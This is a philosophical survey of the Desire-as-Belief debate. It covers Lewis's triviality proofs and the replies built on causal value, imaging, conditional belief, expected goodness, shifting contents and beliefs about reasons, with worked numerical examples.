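Here v(w) is the value of the outcome. When your credence that Meane would stay productive was 0.7, the appointment had an evidential value of 0.78, but your credence that it would be good was 0.69. The appointment would not affect how productive Meane is, so its causal value is 0.69, which matches your credence that it would be good.

Byrne and Hájek suggest that the anti-Humean can avoid Lewis's 1996 proof by measuring desire by causal value instead of evidential value. The proof then fails because it relies on Invariance, the premise that learning A doesn't change A's value, and Invariance is false of causal value. For example, when you learn that Meane got the job, you become more confident that Meane will stay productive, and the causal value of the appointment rises from 0.69 to 0.78. Schwarz proves that, in general, once you learn A, its causal value equals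 the evidential value it already had.

Collins goes further and proves that one form of causal decision theory satisfies Desire-as-Belief. This theory uses a procedure called *imaging*. To suppose that A is true, you move your credence in each world where A is false to the most similar world where A is true. Collins borrows a picture from Bas van Fraassen, in which your credence is mud spread over a table and A is a region of the table. Conditionalizing on A wipes away the mud outside the region, whereas imaging slides that mud to the nearest point inside.

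If every world has value 1 or 0, the causal value U(A) is the total credence on good A-worlds after imaging on A. This equals your original credence in the worlds whose nearest A-world is good. If Å is the proposition that the actual world is one of these, then U(A) = C(Å) whatever your credences are. The equation therefore still holds after you learn any evidence, including "A or Å". In the earlier example, that evidence raised your credence in Å to 2/3 but left V(A) at 1/2. U(A) also rises to 2/3, because you have ruled out the worlds where Meane is passed over and the appointment would have been bad.

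Collins still thinks that people should learn by conditionalization. He reserves imaging for *supposing*, where you have received no evidence for A but consider what would be the case if A were true.

Lewis had anticipated this move and dismissed it in a parenthetical remark that Collins quotes. He considered an act that would serve your ends but would also be evidence that you are doomed to some dreadful misfortune. He thought that you should perform the act, since your doom is outside your control, but that you do not desire to, because you want good news. He held that causal decision theory measures how *choiceworthy* an act is, not how much you desire it.

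Williams grants that Lewis's reply has some plausibility. If you woke up having forgotten which choice you had made, you might well hope that you had made the one that goes with good news. But as Byrne and Hájek object, it is odd to want something to happen, all things considered, have it entirely in your power, and yet be rational in preventing it. Collins doubts that our ordinary concept of desire settles the question, and finds it ironic that Lewis, a founder of causal decision theory, has to set that theory aside here. The reply is also in tension with Lewis's defence of Humeanism, in which he used "desire" for whatever moves us to act. By that standard, the state that moves a rational person to perform the useful act is a desire to perform it.

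More seriously, not every form of causal decision theory blocks the proof. Williams revives it for a form that uses objective chances instead of nearest worlds. In this form, C_A(X) is an agent's best estimate of the chance of X given A. Supposing A twice is the same as supposing it once, so A has the same causal value for someone with credences C_A as for someone with credences C. If both satisfy Desire-as-Belief, then C_A(Å) = C(Å). For an agent who knows all the chances, this means the chance of Å given A equals the chance of Å.

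That is Independence again, with chances in place of credences. Lewis's second step then applies as before. If conditionalizing the original chances on "A or Å" yields possible chances, Independence must hold for them too, but it doesn't. Williams applies a similar argument to a form of the theory that uses hypotheses about causal dependence. For someone who is certain which of these hypotheses is true, causal and evidential value coincide, so Lewis's original proof applies again.

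This leaves imaging, which Williams thinks is a bad guide to action. Suppose you are offered a game in which you flip a fair coin a huge number of times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one. On some leading theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, it is true that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight, so by its standard you should play for the extra sweet. A theory that weights outcomes by their chances gives hell a tiny weight, which is enough to make playing a terrible idea. A defender of imaging could adopt another theory of counterfactuals, but Williams expects similar trouble wherever imaging weights outcomes differently from their chances.

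Bradley and Stefánsson object to both the causal and evidential versions. Your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and will drown unless someone intervenes. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by Desire-as-Belief you desire it to a degree close to 1. But saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving only her, which would require a credence close to 2, and credences cannot exceed 1. If the worst outcome, that both drown, has desirability 0, "twice as desirable" means that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. To keep the thesis, you would need a credence of only about one half that saving Ann would be good, or about one sixth if six friends were in the water.

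The obvious remedy is to let goodness come in degrees, which also blocks Williams's argument from chances. The goodness of an act is then the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances given the act. Someone who knows the chances is certain how good the act is and wants it to exactly that degree, while someone unsure of the chances wants it to the degree that she expects it to be good. The chance-based theory calculates causal value in the same way, so an act's causal value and its expected goodness stay equal whatever the evidence. Williams called it a harmless simplification to treat goodness as all or nothing, but his revived proof depends on it when desire is measured by causal value.

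## Which links between desire and belief about the good survive?

An anti-Humean can also keep all of Lewis's other premises and replace the equation. Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed

V(A) = C(Å|A).

According to the *Desire-as-Conditional-Belief* thesis, you want Meane's appointment as strongly as you believe, on the assumption that it happens, that it would be good. Price's reason, quoted in *Doing What Is Best*, is that when we judge how good something would be, we should suppose that it really happens.

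In Price's example, he is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha, and money is his only joy. Her death this year would be good if and only if he then inherited a fortune, which he will do only if there is no recession. But Agatha would hate to die in a bear market and will try to stay alive through one. Suppose the chance of a recession is 1/2, and Agatha's chance of dying is 1/4 if there is one and 3/4 if there isn't. Price's credence that her death would be good is 1/2. Her death would be evidence against a recession, though, so his credence that it is good given that it happens is 3/4. Jeffrey's formula also gives her death a desirability of 3/4.

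The new equation still holds after the news that made the old one fail. When your colleague told you "A or Å", your credence in Å rose to 2/3, but your credence in Å given A and your desire for A both stayed at 1/2.

Piller objects that Price's equation goes wrong for people who think that everything that happens is good and nothing else is. If they give A a credence of 1/2, he thinks they should also want it to degree 1/2. On the equation, they want both A and not-A to degree 1, because each will be good if it happens. Piller finds this inconsistent, but the equation doesn't commit them to believing that A and not-A are both good. They believe only that whichever one happens will be good, which gives them no reason to hope for either.

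### Desire by Necessity

Lewis had a different complaint, which was that Price's equation turns into a thesis about one fixed object of desire. Apply the equation to a single world w, a complete way things could be. Once you assume that w is actual, nothing is left to be unsure about. Either w belongs to its own halo proposition, the proposition that w would be good, or it doesn't. So V(w) must be 1 or 0. Let G be the set of worlds that belong to their own halo propositions. Averaging by Jeffrey's formula then gives

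V(A) = Σ_w V(w) · C(w|A) = C(G|A).

Halo propositions are fixed, so G is fixed too. Lewis called this thesis *Desire by Necessity*. He dismissed it without trying to refute it, calling it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form".

Campbell explains the verdict by separating two Humean claims. The first is that a rational agent's beliefs don't settle her desires, and the second is that two rational agents with the same starting credences and the same evidence can still want different things. Desire by Necessity contradicts both, since it gives every rational agent the same ultimate object of desire. Lewis was looking for an anti-Humeanism that contradicts only the first. Desire by Necessity still works in a rather Humean way, because V(G) is always 1, whatever you believe, and your other beliefs affect only how likely you think each thing is to bring G with it.

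The collapse also restricts what "good" can mean in Price's equation. C(Å|A) and C(G|A) must be equal for every credence function, so Å and G must be true in exactly the same A-worlds. Meane's appointment could then never be a good thing in a world that is bad overall. This fits Price's example, where only the inheritance matters, but most good things can happen in worlds that are bad overall.

Campbell replies that G may differ between agents. "There is one G for all rational agents" is a stronger claim than "for each rational agent there is a G", and he thinks an anti-Humean needs only the weaker one. But the weaker claim is true of anyone who values every world at either 1 or 0, because we can let G be the set of worlds that she values at 1. A Humean can accept it too. If two agents with the same beliefs can have different Gs, something other than belief must explain the difference, and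 the obvious candidate is their basic desires.

Campbell also argues that Desire-as-Belief itself leads to an equation of this form. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that not-H would be. By Desire-as-Belief, V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0, and Jeffrey's formula then gives

V(tautology) = 1 · C(H) + 0 · C(not H) = C(H).

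When you learn A, the desirability of the tautology becomes V(A) and your credence in H becomes C(H|A). So V(A) = C(H|A), and by Desire-as-Belief, C(Å) = C(H|A). Campbell concludes that C(Å) is a conditional credence. Conditionalizing on A a second time changes nothing, so Independence always holds. He thinks Lewis begged the question by treating A and Å as two ordinary overlapping propositions.

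The derivation is valid, but it doesn't make the thesis tenable. Lewis's 1976 result on conditionals rules out any fixed proposition whose credence always equals C(H|A). If Å is a proposition, it is true in some worlds and false in others, and you can learn "A or Å". Campbell has found another consequence that the thesis can satisfy only if Å is not a fixed proposition.

### Expected goodness

Desire by Necessity still allows only two levels of goodness, which is too few for the case of the drowning friends. Suppose your credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving her and Bob would be. Desire-as-Belief makes saving both only about 5% more desirable than saving Ann alone. But as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, after pulling Ann out of the water you would still risk a great deal to save Bob. Degrees of goodness remove the difficulty, because the world can be good to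 degree 0 if neither survives, 0.5 if one does, and 1 if both do. You can be certain of all this and want each outcome to the right degree.

Broome builds degrees into his thesis of *Desire-as-Expectation*. Let G_g be the proposition that the world is good to degree g. Then

V(A) = Σ_g g · C(G_g|A).

The condition "given A" matters here. Suppose you are unsure what makes a department good. On one theory of value only the quality of its philosophy counts, and a world in which it hires Meane is good to degree 1. On the other, collegiality counts too, and such a world is good only to degree 0.5. Your credence in the first theory is 0.6, so the plain average is

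0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

But you also respect your colleagues' judgement about what matters. If they chose Meane, your credence in the first theory would rise to 0.8, and the expected goodness of the world given the appointment is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Desire-as-Expectation requires you to want the appointment to degree 0.9, but none of your beliefs needs to have that strength. In Broome's words, "an expectation is not a belief". Broome warns against restoring the connection by equating your credence that A is good to degree g with your credence in G_g given A, because this runs into the 1976 result again.

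The thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula if you value each world exactly as much as it is good. The average value of the A-worlds is then their average goodness. Broome argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept this, because they can still disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think people's desires ultimately determine a world's goodness, which anti-Humeans deny. Anti-Humeans also think we sometimes serve the good because of our beliefs about it, with no desires involved except those that result from beliefs alone.

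The values of complete worlds seem to me the right place for Humeans and anti-Humeans to disagree. Jeffrey's formula takes these values as given and constrains only what follows from them. An anti-Humean who thinks that goodness doesn't depend on desire can say that rationality requires you to value worlds according to their goodness as you understand it, and a Humean can deny this. Lewis's proof doesn't support either position.

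Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* challenges the idea that linking desire to expected goodness avoids triviality. It shows that the thesis and three other conditions, which he considers reasonable, can all hold only in trivial cases. Broome's defenders must therefore reject at least one of those three conditions.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Graham Oddie thought that every proof so far makes the mistake of holding Å fixed while the agent learns. In Price's example, Price can work out that his aunt's death has an expected value of 3/4, and so be certain that it is good to degree 3/4. If she then dies in a recession, he should be certain that it is good to degree 0. Conditionalization can't produce this change, because it never lowers a credence of 1. Oddie concluded that propositions about value are like "It is raining", which can be false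 on Monday and true on Tuesday, and that we shouldn't revise our credences in them by conditionalization.

Piller keeps conditionalization and says that the object of the belief has changed. He compares beliefs about goodness to beliefs about your own credences. If evidence moves your credence in p from 1/3 to 2/3, you stop being certain that it is 1/3 and become certain that it is 2/3, without discovering that you were wrong before. If degrees of goodness are expectations, beliefs about them change in the same way.

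Hájek and Pettit turn this idea into a general thesis by reversing the quantifiers. They say that for each pair of credence and value functions and each A, there is an Å such that V(A) = C(Å), so Å can vary from one pair to another. The sentence "A is good" can then express a different proposition after you learn something.

Your colleague's news left you with three equally likely combinations, in two of which the old Å was true. Your desire for the appointment was still 1/2, so "the appointment would be good" must now express a proposition with credence 1/2. If you distinguish only those three combinations, no proposition has credence 1/2, because the available credences are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. You need finer distinctions. For instance, you could split the case in which Å is true and A is false into two equal halves and drop one of them from Å. Hájek and Pettit observe in a footnote that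 some desires may "fall between the cracks" if an agent has only finitely many degrees of belief.

Lewis objected that if we choose a proposition Å just to make the agent's credence in it match the desirability of A, nothing would justify calling Å the proposition that A is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit answer that this easy defence of the link still succeeds, and that the original question was about belief and desire, not objective ethics. Their better answer is that several existing theories of value already make "good" or "right" depend on the agent's state of mind, so nobody has to choose Å just to get the match.

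For "good", they cite the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, on which "A is good" means "I approve of A", and James Dreier's speaker-relativism, on which it means that A meets the relevant standards, which may be the speaker's own. They argue that expressivists are committed to something similar. For "right", they begin with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that best promotes the good. On a plausible version, the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences, so what is right depends on those credences even if goodness is the same for everyone. What is right also depends on the agent's credences if she cares only about not harming others herself, because she can't be sure which act will leave them unharmed.

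These theories escape the proofs, but they don't by themselves imply the equation. Suppose you want Meane's appointment to degree 0.69 and know that you approve of it. Your credence that you approve is then 1, not 0.69. Similarly, if you can calculate which act has the highest expected goodness, you will be certain that it is right, however mildly you want to perform it. For the numbers to match, goodness must come in degrees again. You can be certain that the appointment's expected goodness, as you judge it, is 0.69, and want it to that degree. Collins refuted a thesis of this form, but he assumed that the degree of goodness was objective and that you could be unsure of it. His divided voter, split between 0.9 and 0.1, can still be certain that her own expectation is 0.5.

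Lewis had raised another problem when he rejected a similar account of conditionals. If the meaning of a sentence depends on the speaker's state of mind, it is unclear how two people can disagree about it. When you call the appointment good and your colleague denies it, you report your approval, your colleague reports disapproval, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people usually assume they are alike, so a difference in attitude suggests that one of them has missed information or reasoned badly, which gives them something to argue about. This reply is more convincing for "right", because a difference in credences often means that someone lacks evidence. It explains less when two people know they have different basic values and still take themselves to be contradicting each other.

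Hájek and Pettit concede at the end that a connection between desires and beliefs about how those desires are formed may not conflict with the spirit of Hume's view. They suggest that Hume was denying a necessary connection between desires and beliefs about a world independent of desire.

### When expected goodness needs shifting contents

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Broome's thesis also needs propositions whose contents change. On their reading of Jeffrey, the tautology always has desirability 0, so the desirability of A goes to 0 when you learn A. But conditionalizing on A cannot change C(G_g|A) if G_g is fixed. The two sides of Broome's equation can therefore stay equal only if learning A changes which worlds count as good to degree g.

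In the earlier example, your prospects as a whole were worth 0.59 before the announcement and 0.69 after it. We set the tautology's value at 0 by subtracting the value of your prospects from the value of every other proposition.

| | Fixed scale | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane appointed and productive | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Meane appointed and idle | 0.20 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
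| The appointment | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0 |

A world with a productive Meane was good to degree 0.31 and is now good to degree 0.21, but its place in the ranking hasn't changed. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore think objectivists can accept the shift, since only someone who took the numbers themselves to be objective would reject it. They use the same device to defend a many-levelled version of Desire-as-Belief, because the 1976 result also assumes fixed contents.

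Their argument is only as strong as the case against Invariance, because on the fixed scale nothing has to shift, and Broome's equation holds before and after the announcement. The contents shift here because the zero point of the scale moves, and the ranking of worlds can still be entirely objective. In Hájek and Pettit's theories, they shift because "good" depends on the agent's attitudes or evidence.

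### What an agent has to store and revise

These proposals differ in what an agent must keep track of in order to represent its values.

| Link | What the agent stores | What it revises after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Desire by Necessity | credences in worlds, and one set of good worlds | credences |
| Desire-as-Expectation, fixed scale | credences in worlds, and a degree of goodness for each | credences |
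| Desire-as-Expectation, tautology at 0 | the same | credences, the value of each world, and which worlds belong to each level of goodness |
| Hájek and Pettit's thesis | credences, values, and a rule for what "good" expresses in each state of mind | credences, desirabilities, and the proposition that "good" expresses |

None of the surviving links lets the agent store a separate verdict on each proposition and update it like any other belief. In the example of the two value theories, suppose you had recorded your credence in each theory and how good the appointment would be according to each. You could calculate 0.8 from that record, but to calculate 0.9 you would also need to know how the appointment bears on which theory is true.

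In Bradley and List's construction, worlds differ in their evaluative facts as well as their physical ones. An agent with a fixed G, or a fixed degree of goodness for each world, can then change its mind about what is valuable, because evidence can move its credence from one theory of value to another. Its desire that things be good, whatever that turns out to involve, stays the same. If worlds differ only in their physical facts, the agent can learn how to get what it values, but no evidence can change what it ultimately values.

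### Beliefs about reasons

Lewis's proof doesn't refute Gregory's theory that desires are beliefs about reasons, because the theory isn't a version of any of these equations. V(A) measures how much you want something all things considered. According to *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, you want to do a thing as long as you believe you have some reason to do it, even if you also see much stronger reasons not to. The strength of the desire also doesn't depend on how confident you are that you have the reason.

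Gregory thinks that desires respond to evidence, which raises the question of how a desire can be a belief when you are unsure how much your reason weighs. He found the trailer for *The King's Speech* excruciatingly dull, but came to want to see the film after reviewers and friends told him it was fantastic. Suppose you are evenly split between thinking that your reason to see a film has weight 0.9 and thinking that it has weight 0.1. Gregory could say that you want to see it to degree 0.5, the expected weight. But then the strength of your desire summarizes several beliefs, and it is harder to say which belief the desire is. Or he could say that the weight of a reason depends on your evidence, so that you can be certain that it is 0.5. A single belief then has the right content, but that content must change as you learn, as in Hájek and Pettit's thesis. Both answers are consistent with Bayesian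 learning.

Gregory's critics have mostly raised psychological objections instead. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that he overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that a rival view, on which desires are more like perceptions of value, does better. Milona describes someone who, after working in the hot sun, feels strongly drawn to drink from a vat of paint because its colour and creamy texture recall a strawberry smoothie. This person knows the paint would taste awful and is convinced there is no reason to drink it. Gregory can deny that the attraction is a desire, but if it is one, some desires are not beliefs about reasons, however the decision theory turns out.
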